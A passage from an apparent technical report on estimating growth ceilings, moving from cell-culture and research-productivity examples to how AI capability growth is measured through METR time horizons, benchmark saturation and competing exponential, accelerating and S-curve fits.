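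A dense start also helps when a fixed stock of food sets the limit, although the final amount of cells then depends on the starting amount. In the earlier *E. coli* example, the sugar could produce 0.2 grams of cells per litre, and a culture starting with 0.1 milligrams per litre took a little over eight hours to use it up. A culture starting with 0.1 grams per litre would stop growing at 0.3 grams after about 72 minutes. Subtracting the starting amount from the final amount would then give the 0.2 grams that the sugar can support, and this result would be available nearly seven hours before the thinner culture reached its limit.

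### How far the ceiling can move before the fit worsens

An analyst can check whether a set of readings determines the ceiling by calculating a profile likelihood. The likelihood of a curve is the probability it gives to the readings obtained. The analyst fixes the ceiling at a trial value, adjusts the growth rate and starting size to make the likelihood as high as possible, and records that highest likelihood. Repeating this for many trial ceilings gives the profile. The readings determine the ceiling if the profile peaks and falls away on both sides, while a flat profile means that many ceilings fit the readings about equally well.

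The usual 95% confidence interval for the ceiling contains every value for which the natural log of the likelihood is within 1.92 of its maximum. If the errors are normally distributed, this log falls by half the increase in the sum of squared residuals, with each residual measured in standard deviations of the error.

Suppose the analyst has 12 monthly readings, with errors of 10%, of the quantity that doubles every 4.3 months and has reached an eighth of its ceiling. Doubling the ceiling and refitting the other constants lowers the log-likelihood by only about 0.02, and removing the ceiling lowers it by about 0.1. The 95% interval for the ceiling therefore has a lower end but no upper end.

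Fisher information can hide this one-sidedness because it describes the likelihood only around a single value, which implies an equal margin of error on either side. Liu and colleagues prefer profile likelihoods because the assumption of a symmetrical peak fails when the data do not determine a constant.

### Choosing when to measure and what to disturb

A few readings at well-chosen times can be more informative than many at regular intervals. In *Optimal experimental design for parameter estimation in the presence of observation noise*, Qi and Baker (2025) simulated logistic growth that started at 9% of its ceiling and ran for 80 units of time, until it was practically flat. Each reading had an error with a standard deviation of 6% of the ceiling. Five equally spaced readings could not determine the growth rate or the starting size, because all but the first came after the population had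 passed 80% of its ceiling.

A computer search for better measurement times put some readings in two clusters within the first 20 time units and the rest near the end of the run. The population rose from 9% to 84% of its ceiling during those first 20 units. Five readings at the chosen times were enough to determine all three constants. The readings that determined the ceiling still came from the flat part of the curve, so good timing reduces the number of readings needed but does not locate the ceiling early.

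The best times to measure also depend on whether errors tend to persist from one reading to the next. If they do, two readings taken close together largely repeat the same error. In that case, Qi and Baker's search placed most readings in the first half of the run and usually only one at the end. When they treated persistent errors as independent, the estimated ceiling appeared more certain than it was.

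An experimenter can also disturb the process and watch the response. Liu and colleagues simulated this for their cell culture, which has three constants that ordinary growth data cannot separate. They temporarily lowered K, the level at which the cells would stop multiplying, from 3,900, as an experimenter might by removing nutrients. Lowering K by 50 was not enough, but lowering it by 200 for ten hours, starting ten hours into the run, made all three constants identifiable.

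Lowering K at the start of the run did not work, because K hardly affects a thin culture. A very short reduction left too few readings at the lowered K, and a very long one left too few at the normal K. Adding a toxin to raise the death rate would not separate the constants at any dose, because combinations of constants that gave identical curves without the toxin would still give identical curves with it.

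This experiment separates the causes of a ceiling but does not find the ceiling sooner. The effective ceiling of 2,600 was already clear because the 25-hour run almost reached it. To find a limit sooner, an experimenter has to change the supply much more. An *E. coli* culture with a tenth of the sugar would reach its ceiling after about 6.7 hours instead of 8.2, and because the yield is constant, multiplying its growth by ten predicts the growth of the culture with all the sugar. Little time is saved because the last tenfold increase takes just over three doublings, and a culture with less sugar also grows somewhat more slowly.

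### Fluctuations around the ceiling

Natural populations go on fluctuating after they have stopped growing. In November 2026, *Cotangent-lift inference of stochastic microbial dynamics* gave exact formulas for a logistic population whose growth rate varies at random. If the noise is not too strong, the population settles into a stable long-run distribution of sizes. With M for the average size and V for the variance, the formulas imply

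L = M + V/M

A population that averages 800 with a standard deviation of 400 therefore has a ceiling of 1,000. The distribution does not reveal the growth rate, because a higher rate speeds up every rise and fall without changing how often each size occurs.

The formula works only for a population whose size has settled. A growing population passes through each size, so a tally of its sizes reflects only its growth.

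Fluctuations during growth contain some information about the ceiling, because crowding pulls a population back towards its expected course after a disturbance. On a logistic curve, a small percentage disturbance shrinks in proportion to 1 - f, where f is the fraction of the ceiling reached. If a population at 5% of its ceiling rises 10% above its expected size, it will still be about 9.5% above after one initial doubling time, whereas without a ceiling it would stay 10% above. At the ceiling, the excess halves in the same time. The pull is therefore easy to measure only when growth has nearly stopped.

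Measurement error can also imitate this pull. When error makes a reading too high, the next is usually lower, as if crowding had pushed the population back. Ecologists have found false signs of crowding in census data for this reason, according to *Cotangent-lift inference of stochastic microbial dynamics*. In its simulations, the true recovery time was 30 hours. The standard method, which compares each reading with the next, estimated about 44 hours without measurement error, 35 with moderate error and 28 with larger error. Comparing consecutive readings cannot distinguish slow recovery with a lot of measurement error from faster recovery with less, but comparing readings over two different intervals can, at least for small fluctuations around the ceiling.

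### Output per unit of input

Growth can look steady only because people are putting more and more effort into it. Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years, is the best-known example. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Bloom, Jones and colleagues found that this doubling had come to require more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

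In an earlier version of the paper, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) estimated the effective number of researchers by dividing semiconductor firms' research spending by the wages of highly skilled workers. They then divided the growth rate of transistor numbers, about 35% a year, by this number to get research productivity. Research productivity fell by an average of 6.8% a year between 1971 and 2014, halving about every ten years. The total fall was between 8-fold and 26-fold, depending on which spending they counted across the industry.

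Their discussion uses an equation that explains how falling returns can stay hidden. With y for the number of transistors per chip, S for research effort and a for a constant, it is

y'/y = aSy^(-β)

The exponent β measures how quickly progress becomes harder as y rises. If effort grows at a constant relative rate s, the equation allows y to grow at the constant rate s/β. For semiconductors, s is about 7% a year and β is about 0.2, which gives 35% a year. This growth is a straight line on a logarithmic plot, just as it would be if β were zero and constant effort were enough.

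The two cases separate when effort stops growing. If β is zero, growth continues at 35% a year. If β is 0.2, the relative growth rate after t years is

0.35/(1 + 0.07t)

It falls to 26% after five years and to half its old value after about 14. A forecaster can expect this slowdown before it begins by tracking effort as well as output, but not from the output curve alone.

But falling productivity is weak evidence of an approaching ceiling. In this equation y grows forever even with constant effort, although each doubling takes longer. The β of 0.2 is also low, compared with more than 3 for the US economy as a whole. Bloom and colleagues conclude that research productivity in semiconductors fell fast because effort grew fast, not because returns diminished unusually sharply. They also treat the growth of transistor numbers as constant, so the measured fall in productivity is just the inverse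 of the rise in effort and adds no information about how close chips are to a physical limit.

The result also depends on the unit of output. Bloom and colleagues count a given percentage improvement as the same amount of progress at any size. They acknowledge that they chose this definition for convenience, and that their question is whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. Over the 43 years, transistor numbers rose about three-million-fold, so the number added per researcher each year rose more than 160,000-fold. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects that exponential growth should not be the default standard just because models of it are easy to write down.

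Research productivity may also fall for reasons unrelated to the difficulty of the problem. Bloom and colleagues mention that established firms may spend more on research that defends their market position, and that cuts in basic research may have made applied work less productive. The measured fall also depends on which firms are included. For Intel alone it is 347-fold, largely because Intel was tiny in 1971.

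### Processes that happen only once

Forecasters can't vary the starting size of a process that happens only once. For example, they can't restart the US population of 1790 at 150 million to see how fast it would grow. They can compare similar cases at different sizes, such as countries or cities, but only by assuming that the same damping function applies to all of them.

Researchers can measure a single process more often and more accurately, but they cannot measure it near its ceiling before growth gets there. They can sometimes disturb the process, for example by restricting an input for a few months, or study an accidental shortage. The change in growth indicates whether that input is limiting now, but a different input may run short later. Researchers can also record fluctuations, which help mainly once growth has almost stopped.

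Of these measurements, only output per unit of input is both fully available from a single history and useful long before the ceiling. Forecasters can apply it to AI, where the main inputs are computing power and research effort. To predict when growth will slow, they also need to know how long the inputs can keep growing.

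## How is AI capability growth measured, and can the tests run out first?

AI ability has no natural unit, as cell populations and oil production do, so researchers have to construct a measure before they can forecast its growth. A test can run out of hard questions. Its results then flatten or become too imprecise to use while the models keep improving, and a forecaster could mistake this for saturation in the models' ability.

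### From timed tasks to a time horizon

The best-known measure comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) describes a model's ability by its time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take to do the tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

METR assembled 170 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person a few seconds, such as picking out the shell script from four file names, and the longest take up to 30 hours. METR hired skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks, and used the geometric mean of the successful times as each task's length. For 21 tasks without human timings, its researchers estimated the length.

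Each AI model then attempted every task about eight times, using software tools. For each model, Kwa and colleagues fitted the curve

p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

where p is the probability of success, t the length of the task, h the time horizon and β a measure of how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half. Horizons at 80% success were four to six times shorter than at 50%. If the factor is five, β is about 0.86, and the model succeeds at about 20% of tasks five times as long as its horizon.

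This is a logistic curve, but it describes how a single model's success varies with task length, not saturation over time. To measure growth, Kwa and colleagues plotted the logarithm of each model's horizon against its release date and fitted a straight line. Horizons rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, to 110 minutes for o3 in 2025, doubling about every 207 days.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, and AI agents usually finish a task several times faster than people do. A model's chance of success also varies between tasks of that length, rather than being 50% on each. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

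### The same progress on three scales

Most AI tests report the percentage of questions answered correctly, which must flatten as it approaches 100%. Under METR's formula, if the time horizon grows exponentially at a steady rate, the score on tasks of any given length follows an S-shaped logistic curve over time.

The research group Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, cites a rule of thumb that about five points on this index correspond to a doubling of the 80% time horizon. Epoch AI estimates that the best models have gained 14 points a year since late 2024, according to the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Together these figures imply that the horizon doubles about every 4.3 months.

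The table applies that rate to an imaginary series of models whose 50% horizon starts at ten minutes, with β fixed at 0.86.

| Years since start | Rise in the index | Time horizon | Success rate on one-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 points | 10 minutes | 18% |
| 1 | 14 points | 1.2 hours | 53% |
| 2 | 28 points | 8 hours | 86% |
| 3 | 42 points | 56 hours | 97% |
| 4 | 56 points | 390 hours | 99% |

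The index rises in a straight line, the horizon grows exponentially and the success rate levels off, although all three columns describe the same models. An analyst who fitted an S-curve to the success rate would correctly find a ceiling at 100%, but that ceiling applies to the score, not to the models' ability.

None of these scales is the true one. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* argues that test scores can show that one model is better than another, but not how many times better. Progress can therefore be slowing on one scale but not on another. If new models stop outperforming old ones, however, progress levels off on every scale.

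Time horizons have a practical meaning, so they are useful for forecasting when AI could take over work of a given length. But they can exaggerate changes in ability. Kwa and colleagues point out that an AI with fully general abilities could technically have an infinite horizon. To become infinite by a particular date, the horizon would have to grow faster than any exponential, even if the index kept rising at a constant rate.

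An index built from many tests still needs new tests as models master the existing ones. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* was limited mainly by a shortage of tests that cover a wide enough range of models.

### When too few tasks defeat the best models

A time horizon has no upper limit, but the tasks used to measure it have a maximum length. METR calculates its margins of error by redrawing the set of tasks at random thousands of times and recalculating the horizon for each draw. When a model fails only a few tasks, some draws contain hardly any failures, and the fitted curve then puts the 50% point far beyond the longest task. The many shorter tasks that the model completes still rule out a very low horizon. The margin of error therefore has a fairly firm lower end and an upper end that may be almost anywhere, much like an early estimate of a ceiling.

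Only 14 of the original 170 tasks took people eight hours or more. METR estimated a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 50 minutes to about 21 hours. In January 2026 METR introduced Time Horizon 1.1, a revised set of 228 tasks. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53 others, some of which were confusing or easy to cheat on. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose to 31. The estimate for Opus 4.5 became 5 hours 20 minutes, and its interval narrowed to between 2 hours 50 minutes and about 12 hours.

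The interval was wide again for the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5 and had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. Cotra (2026) reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The lower end equals the central estimate for Opus 4.5, and the upper end is 12 times as high. At one doubling every 4.3 months, that range covers nearly 16 months of progress, so this measurement alone could not show whether growth had stopped or sped up.

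Comparisons between models are more reliable than these intervals suggest. An unusually easy set of tasks raises every model's estimate, so much of the error is shared. Kwa and colleagues are therefore more confident in the slope of the trend than in any single horizon. Comparisons become less reliable when the newest models complete nearly all the tasks, because few tasks are left to distinguish them.

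In April 2026, Lee warned in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's chart "might be obsolete soon". In May, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to the chart and noted that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Marcus objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that the models have exhausted the tasks only at the 50% success level and that plenty of headroom remains at 80%. Naam gives Mythos Preview's 80% horizon as four hours, well within the measurable range. Using 80% horizons would keep the test useful for only two more doublings, or about nine months at the same rate.

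Longer tasks are also harder to time. METR had human timings for only 5 of the 31 long tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 and used estimates for the rest. If those estimates were half the true lengths, then once models reached that range, the measured horizon would be about half the true value, and growth would appear to be one doubling short.

Errors in the time estimates for short tasks can have the opposite effect, making growth look faster. Kwa and colleagues repeated their analysis on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems with estimated completion times. The estimates understated how long METR's contractors needed for the easiest problems, which lowered the measured horizons of weaker models. This helps explain why the doubling time was about 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks.

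Even a careful revision of the test tasks can change the measured growth rate. With the new tasks, METR's estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, while its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. The doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 to 131 days, making measured growth about a quarter faster. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. The change in measured growth is about twice as large as the slowdown in a logistic curve that has reached an eighth of its ceiling.

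In November 2026, METR published results from harder tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), many of the added tasks would take people far longer than the original ones, and some are open-ended. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

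As models improve, adding tasks hard enough to test them takes more human time. The first time horizons drew on more than 800 human attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total. The same number of hours would cover only about 25 attempts at a 100-hour task. If horizons keep doubling every few months, the hours needed to time each new task will double just as often, unless METR relies even more on estimates.

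### Tests that may overstate progress

Critics also worry that the tests make AI look more capable than it is. METR's tasks are self-contained and scored automatically, whereas most real work depends on earlier conversations, other people and judgments about quality. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin calls many of the tasks extremely unrealistic and the sample of human testers small and biased.

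Kwa and colleagues found some support for the first criticism. Models did worse on "messier" tasks, such as those with limited resources or a changing environment, than on cleaner tasks of the same length. The human timings also came from people with little background knowledge of each task. On a small set of problems in METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. A task that takes a contractor ten hours might therefore take a maintainer between half an hour and two hours.

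These findings concern the level of ability more than its growth. If a test overstates every horizon by the same factor, the trend line on a logarithmic plot is too high but its slope is correct. Kwa and colleagues found similar trends on the messier and cleaner tasks. An overstatement that increases over time would be a bigger problem for forecasters, because it would make growth look faster than it is.

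Naam argued in November 2026 that the gap is large and widening, using data from OpenAI and Google on work their own staff gave to AI agents. He estimated that agents succeeded 80% of the time on tasks about nine minutes long at Google and 16 minutes long at OpenAI, after adjusting the OpenAI figure for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Time horizons estimated from the capabilities index were 41 and 33 times as long, roughly six and nine hours. He also found that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than those estimates implied. The Google data cover only one period, so they cannot show growth.

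The benchmark side of this comparison is partly an extrapolation, because Naam converted index scores into time horizons and both results are longer than the four hours he gives for Mythos Preview's measured 80% horizon. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) provides a check on the other side. It reports that agents' success rates at least roughly doubled on two groups of long tasks. The last two rows of the table come from fitting METR's formula to those rates, with 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the typical task lengths.

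| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | about 50 minutes | about 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes |

The 80% horizons are rough, because they come from extending the curve to tasks much shorter than those in the data. But they support Naam on both their level and their slow growth. The 50% horizon, however, doubled in about five months, not much slower than on METR's tasks.

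The gap between benchmark and workplace is also smaller at a 50% success rate. Marcus gives the longest 50% horizon on METR's chart as 16 hours, about seven times OpenAI's 2.2 hours. If OpenAI's estimates of human time are for people who know its code, the METR contractors' lack of context could explain a sevenfold gap. But the 16-hour figure dates from the spring, so the gap for October's models may be larger.

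Impossible tasks could explain part of the weak result at 80%. If a tenth of the tasks were too ambiguous or badly set up for any agent to complete, then with a β of 0.86 the 80% horizon would be cut by more than half, but the 50% horizon by less than a quarter. As models improve, such tasks would make up a growing share of the remaining failures and hold the 80% horizon down further. Naam's adjustment is meant to correct for this, but its size is uncertain.

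OpenAI's measurements have other weaknesses. *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), the first report in the series, used an AI system to judge whether tasks had succeeded and excluded those with uncertain outcomes. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention, so the success rate overstated what agents could do alone. The November figures cover work that agents completed on their own.

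According to the Russian news report, OpenAI also warned in November that its staff may have delegated different tasks as the models improved. This could hide progress. Agents succeeded at 79% of requests to monitor training runs but only 25% of requests to write code for running finished models. If these were the only two kinds of request and monitoring fell from 60% to 40% of the total, overall success would drop from 57% to 47% with no change in the agents.

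In *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, Hanania used Naam's chart to answer a critic who had inferred from METR's and Epoch AI's trends that AI was progressing rapidly towards being very powerful. The chart is good evidence that benchmark horizons do not carry over directly to everyday research work. It is weaker evidence that growth in ability is slowing, because the tasks in OpenAI's data change from month to month. OpenAI could remove that uncertainty by giving each new model the same sample of past requests.

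## Do the AI data show growth slowing, holding or speeding up?

AI time horizons have grown faster since 2024 than before, and METR's measurements up to November 2026 show no slowdown. Exponential, accelerating and saturating curves often fitted the earlier data about equally well. Later measurements ruled out the curves that levelled off by mid-2026, but they cannot rule out a higher ceiling.

### METR's exponential and the alternatives

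Kwa and colleagues assumed exponential growth and fitted a straight line to the logarithms of the horizons. They estimated a doubling time of 207 days (95% interval 166 to 240 days), and the line accounts for at least 96% of the variation in the logarithms. Linear growth and a hyperbola like von Foerster's population curve both fitted poorly.

METR also considered an S-curve and a curve that rises faster than an exponential, but it had data on only 12 frontier models and thought the extra constants would probably fit noise. METR writes in its appendix that, without signs of levelling off, it is "essentially impossible to predict when or if it will plateau". It adds on its web page that small differences in the data would lead to wildly different estimates of the ceiling. A logistic curve with a very distant ceiling fits just as well as an exponential, so METR isn't quite right when it calls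 the logistic curve a poor fit on that page.

In 2025 there were already hints of faster growth. Without the very short tasks, the trend from 2023 to 2025 was about 20% steeper than the trend since 2019, though the difference was within the margin of error. o3's horizon was also further above the long-run line than chance would easily explain. A line through the 2024 and 2025 models alone was steeper still, but it was based on only seven models.

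Long-range forecasts depend much more on the slope than on the current level. Starting from a horizon of 39 minutes for OpenAI's o1, Kwa and colleagues calculated that models would reach a horizon of one working month (167 hours) 4.8 years after o1's release. Doubling the doubling time would delay this by 4.8 years, while halving the estimate of o1's true horizon would delay it by only 0.6 years.

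The slope is also the more reliable of the two. METR (2026) estimated that other reasonable ways of relating success to task length would lower recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%. When ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in the human completion times, the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave the hardest tasks to its fastest people, which would make those tasks seem shorter than they are and measured growth slower than true growth.

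### An S-curve with its inflection point in June 2025

In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani of the University of Pennsylvania argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that the same data support a plateau at least as well as continued exponential growth. They fitted a logistic curve to METR's horizons for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025. The curve's inflection point fell on 6 June 2025, five months before the end of the data.

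They said this contradicted METR, which by their account had fitted an S-curve and found an inflection point far in the future. In the current version of its appendix, METR doesn't claim this and says only that nobody can predict the date.

Ge and colleagues compared five curves by their mean squared error, the average of the squared differences between the fitted and measured horizons. The last column gives the square root of this error, as a typical error in minutes. Three of the curves belong to a second model, which multiplies base ability by reasoning ability.

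| Curve | Mean squared error | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Single S-curve | 27 | 5 minutes |
| Base and reasoning, both S-curves | 204 | 14 minutes |
| METR's exponential | 340 | 18 minutes |
| Base and reasoning, both flexible curves | 512 | 23 minutes |
| Base and reasoning, both exponential | 2,875 | 54 minutes |

The single S-curve's apparently easy win comes from a comparison that favours it. Ge and colleagues chose the curve's constants to minimise this error, while METR's line minimises the squared error in the logarithms of the horizons. An error in minutes also depends almost entirely on the latest models, because the earliest horizons are only seconds long. A single forecast about three and a half hours too high for one recent model could produce even the worst score in the table.

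The fitted curve can be roughly reconstructed from METR's horizons at the time. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives 92 minutes for o3, 110 for xAI's Grok 4 and 137 for GPT-5, all released between April and August 2025. An inflection point in June 2025, where the curve reaches half its ceiling, implies a ceiling of about 206 minutes (3.4 hours). With an initial doubling time of 87 days, such a curve comes within 10 minutes of all three horizons and of o1's 39 minutes.

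However, this curve, extended back to February 2019, gives GPT-2 a horizon of about a ten-thousandth of a second. METR measured 2 seconds, about 16,000 times as long. This miss adds only 0.001 square minutes to the total squared error, while a 9-minute miss on GPT-5 adds 81. On a logarithmic scale, the miss on GPT-2 would be large enough to rule out the curve.

Logarithms suit these data better because the uncertainty in a horizon is roughly proportional to its size, often a factor of two in each direction. A 9-minute difference for GPT-5 is therefore well within the noise, and a fit in minutes mostly favors curves that match random variation in the latest models. But METR's logarithmic fit counts each model equally, so a few recent models below the line would hardly change its slope, and a real slowdown would take time to show.

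S-curves fitted to early data tend to place the inflection point close to the end of the data, even when growth is far from its peak. The fitted inflection date of 6 June 2025, which was close to the end of the data, was therefore weak evidence of a slowdown.

### Multiplying S-curves together

Ge and colleagues also suggested that progress in base models, from more data and larger size, had levelled off, and that training models to reason step by step had then become the main source of improvement. If overall ability is the product of several such technologies, each following its own S-curve, its growth can look exponential for a long time and then stop when no new technology arrives.

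They proved a theorem about a simplified version, in which k logistic curves with evenly spaced inflection points multiply together. Before the first inflection point, growth is approximately exponential. Between the first and last, growth continues but its percentage rate steadily falls. After the last, the product is at least a quarter of its ceiling.

The theorem is correct, but it describes growth whose relative rate never rises. When quantities are multiplied together, their relative growth rates add. In the theorem's units, a component that has reached a fraction f of its ceiling contributes 1 - f to the total rate. The total starts at k, falls by roughly 1 as each component passes through its S-curve, and ends at zero. It never rises because the logarithm of a logistic curve is concave, meaning that its slope always falls, and a sum of concave curves is also concave.

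Measured growth did the opposite. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) estimated separate doubling times for 2024 and 2025. The table also includes METR's long-run figure and the 3.6-month doubling time that Kinniment and colleagues reported in November 2026. The single-year estimates rely on few models.

| Estimate | Doubling time | Relative growth rate per year |
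|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 207 days | 1.2 |
| 2024 | 185 days | 1.4 |
| 2025 | 135 days | 1.9 |
| Reported in November 2026 | about 110 days | 2.3 |

No product of rising logistic curves can reproduce this pattern, regardless of how many curves it includes or where their inflection points fall. The simplified version also oddly implies that a technology contributes its full initial growth rate before anyone invents it, so training in reasoning would already have been improving GPT-2.

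The equation that Ge and colleagues fitted to the data avoids both problems. With b for base ability, r for reasoning ability, and γ₁ and γ₂ for constants, it is

h = γ₁b(1 + γ₂r)

where h is the time horizon. The reasoning term applies only to models trained to reason. For all others the bracket equals 1, so reasoning contributes nothing before it exists. As r begins to rise, the relative growth rate of the bracket can rise from near zero, which allows a real acceleration. The theorem doesn't cover this equation, so the proof gives no direct support to the forecast from the fit.

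The fit put the inflection point for base ability on 21 November 2024, shortly after OpenAI released its first reasoning model, and the one for reasoning ability on 6 June 2026. The projection stayed close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and then levelled off.

Later data can also test this equation. The bracket's relative growth rate always peaks before r reaches its inflection point. If γ₂ were 24, for example, it would peak when reasoning had reached a sixth of its ceiling, and fall about 30% from there by the inflection point. Relative growth in base ability falls throughout. If the fitted dates were right, overall relative growth should therefore have been falling before June 2026.

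Ge and colleagues said they aimed to show how fragile exponential forecasts are rather than make a rigorous forecast of their own, and they considered continued exponential growth plausible. They acknowledged that they had tested every curve on the data used to fit it, that their model had more constants than METR's, and that comparing errors across different fitting methods was unfair. They also said that nobody had yet validated the assumption that abilities multiply. Their plateau depends on no further breakthrough on the scale of reasoning, and they left the question of whether one will come to people with knowledge of the field. The version for the International Conference on Machine Learning, *Position*, also calls for more rigorous ways to evaluate AI forecasts.

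### Four curves that agree about the past

*METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* tests the choice of curve more evenly. It uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates students' abilities and the difficulty of exam questions together, with AI models as the students and METR's tasks as the questions. A task's expected difficulty rises with the logarithm of the time people need to complete it, but tasks of the same length can differ in difficulty.

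The analysis fits four curves for how ability changes with release date. The first is a straight line, which means exponential growth in the time horizon because ability is on the same logarithmic scale as task length. The quadratic curve accelerates, the power law can accelerate or slow down, and the saturating curve is an S-curve with a ceiling on ability. All four use the same method to relate ability to success, so the comparison avoids the mismatch in Ge and colleagues' table.

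On the Time Horizon 1.1 tasks, the four curves predicted results left out of the fit about equally well, but their forecasts were very different. The table gives the expected dates, with 95% intervals, at which the 50% horizon reaches one month and 125 years of human work. Some forecasters associate the 125-year horizon with AI that could automate coding.

| Ability over time | One month | 125 years |
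|---|---|---|
| Linear | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| Saturating | almost never | almost never |

Each interval assumes that its curve is the right one. The interval for a one-month horizon is only 14 months wide under linear growth in ability, but the saturating curve almost never reaches a one-month horizon. An analyst who reported only one row would leave out most of the uncertainty.

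The power-law fit did not support growth slower than exponential, but a curve with a ceiling fitted just as well. An S-curve in ability accelerates at first, so it can match the recent speed-up as well as a quadratic does and then level off soon after the data end. Acceleration in the logarithm of the horizon is therefore not evidence against a ceiling.

The analysis also included a curve that becomes infinite at a finite date. The data hardly changed the prior for that date, so they contained almost no information about whether or when such an explosion would happen.

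METR staff questioned some of these results. One noted that METR has data back to 2019 and expected most of the curves to fit the earlier trend badly. He thought the linear curve and a slightly accelerating power law would do best over the whole period. The four curves still scored similarly when refitted to all the data, but the data had a kink around mid-2024 that no single smooth curve followed well. The analysis treats the data after the kink as more useful for forecasting. That is reasonable if the process changed, but using only those data leaves less than two years of growth from which to choose a curve.

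The replies also disputed the claim that METR's 80% horizons were about ten times too long. For the latest model discussed, probably Claude Opus 4.5, the analysis put the 80% horizon at about 110 minutes for a task of average difficulty for its length and 5 minutes for a task picked at random. METR's own figure was 42 minutes. METR staff said their method was closer to the random-task definition, and the analyst withdrew the statement that METR used the average-difficulty one.

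A statistician who works with METR had built a similar model and found 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. He suspected that the analysis had mistaken errors in estimated task times for real differences in difficulty. This disagreement has little effect on whether growth appears to be slowing, because it shifts the whole curve up or down, but it can change forecast dates. If ability grows linearly, switching to the random-task definition moves the predicted date of a one-month horizon at 80% success from February 2029 to October 2030.

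### Testing curves on models they have not seen

A curve that fits the past closely may still forecast badly, so Epoch AI compared curves by their forecasts. In April 2026 it published tests of eight curves on four measures of ability: its own Capabilities Index, the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon, an index built from several mathematics tests, and an index built from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems.

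Epoch AI fitted each curve to the models released up to a certain date and used it to predict later ones. It then added one more observation and repeated the process. The main score was the average error over the following six months. To see whether the ranking depended on any single model, Epoch AI left out observations in turn and checked whether a different curve came first.

Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration compared with a single straight line through the data since 2023. The best forecasts for these three came from two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The line for reasoning models started higher and was about two to three times as steep. Several smoothly accelerating curves did nearly as well on individual measures, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate.

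The two-line model uses information about which AI models had reasoning training, which is not in the growth curve. Nobody could have estimated the line for those AI models from the scores that came before them. The two-line model could therefore forecast well soon after the change without having predicted it.

WeirdML was the exception, because a single straight line gave the best forecasts. Its problems allow only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that developers had not focused on in training. It also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a change of pace would have been hard to detect. Progress was still fast. *WeirdML Time Horizons* estimates that horizons on these problems doubled about every five months from June 2023 to February 2026, based on a language model's estimates of how long people would need to solve them.

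The study was better suited to detecting acceleration than saturation. None of the eight curves Epoch AI included had a ceiling, so no result could have favoured an S-curve. Only two, the separate lines for reasoning models and the line with one breakpoint, could bend downward. If growth had slowed, the accelerating curves would have forecast badly and a straight line would probably have come first.

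Its three accelerating measures also cover mainly programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Developers can train models on such tasks by rewarding correct results, and Epoch AI warns that other abilities may not have sped up in the same way.

### What the measurements of 2026 ruled out

The single S-curve failed almost immediately. It implied a ceiling of 3.4 hours, but METR had already published a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 in December 2025. That result was not decisive, because its 95% interval started at 1 hour 50 minutes. On 20 February 2026, 16 days after the date on Ge and colleagues' preprint, METR added Claude Opus 4.6. Cotra gives its horizon as about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

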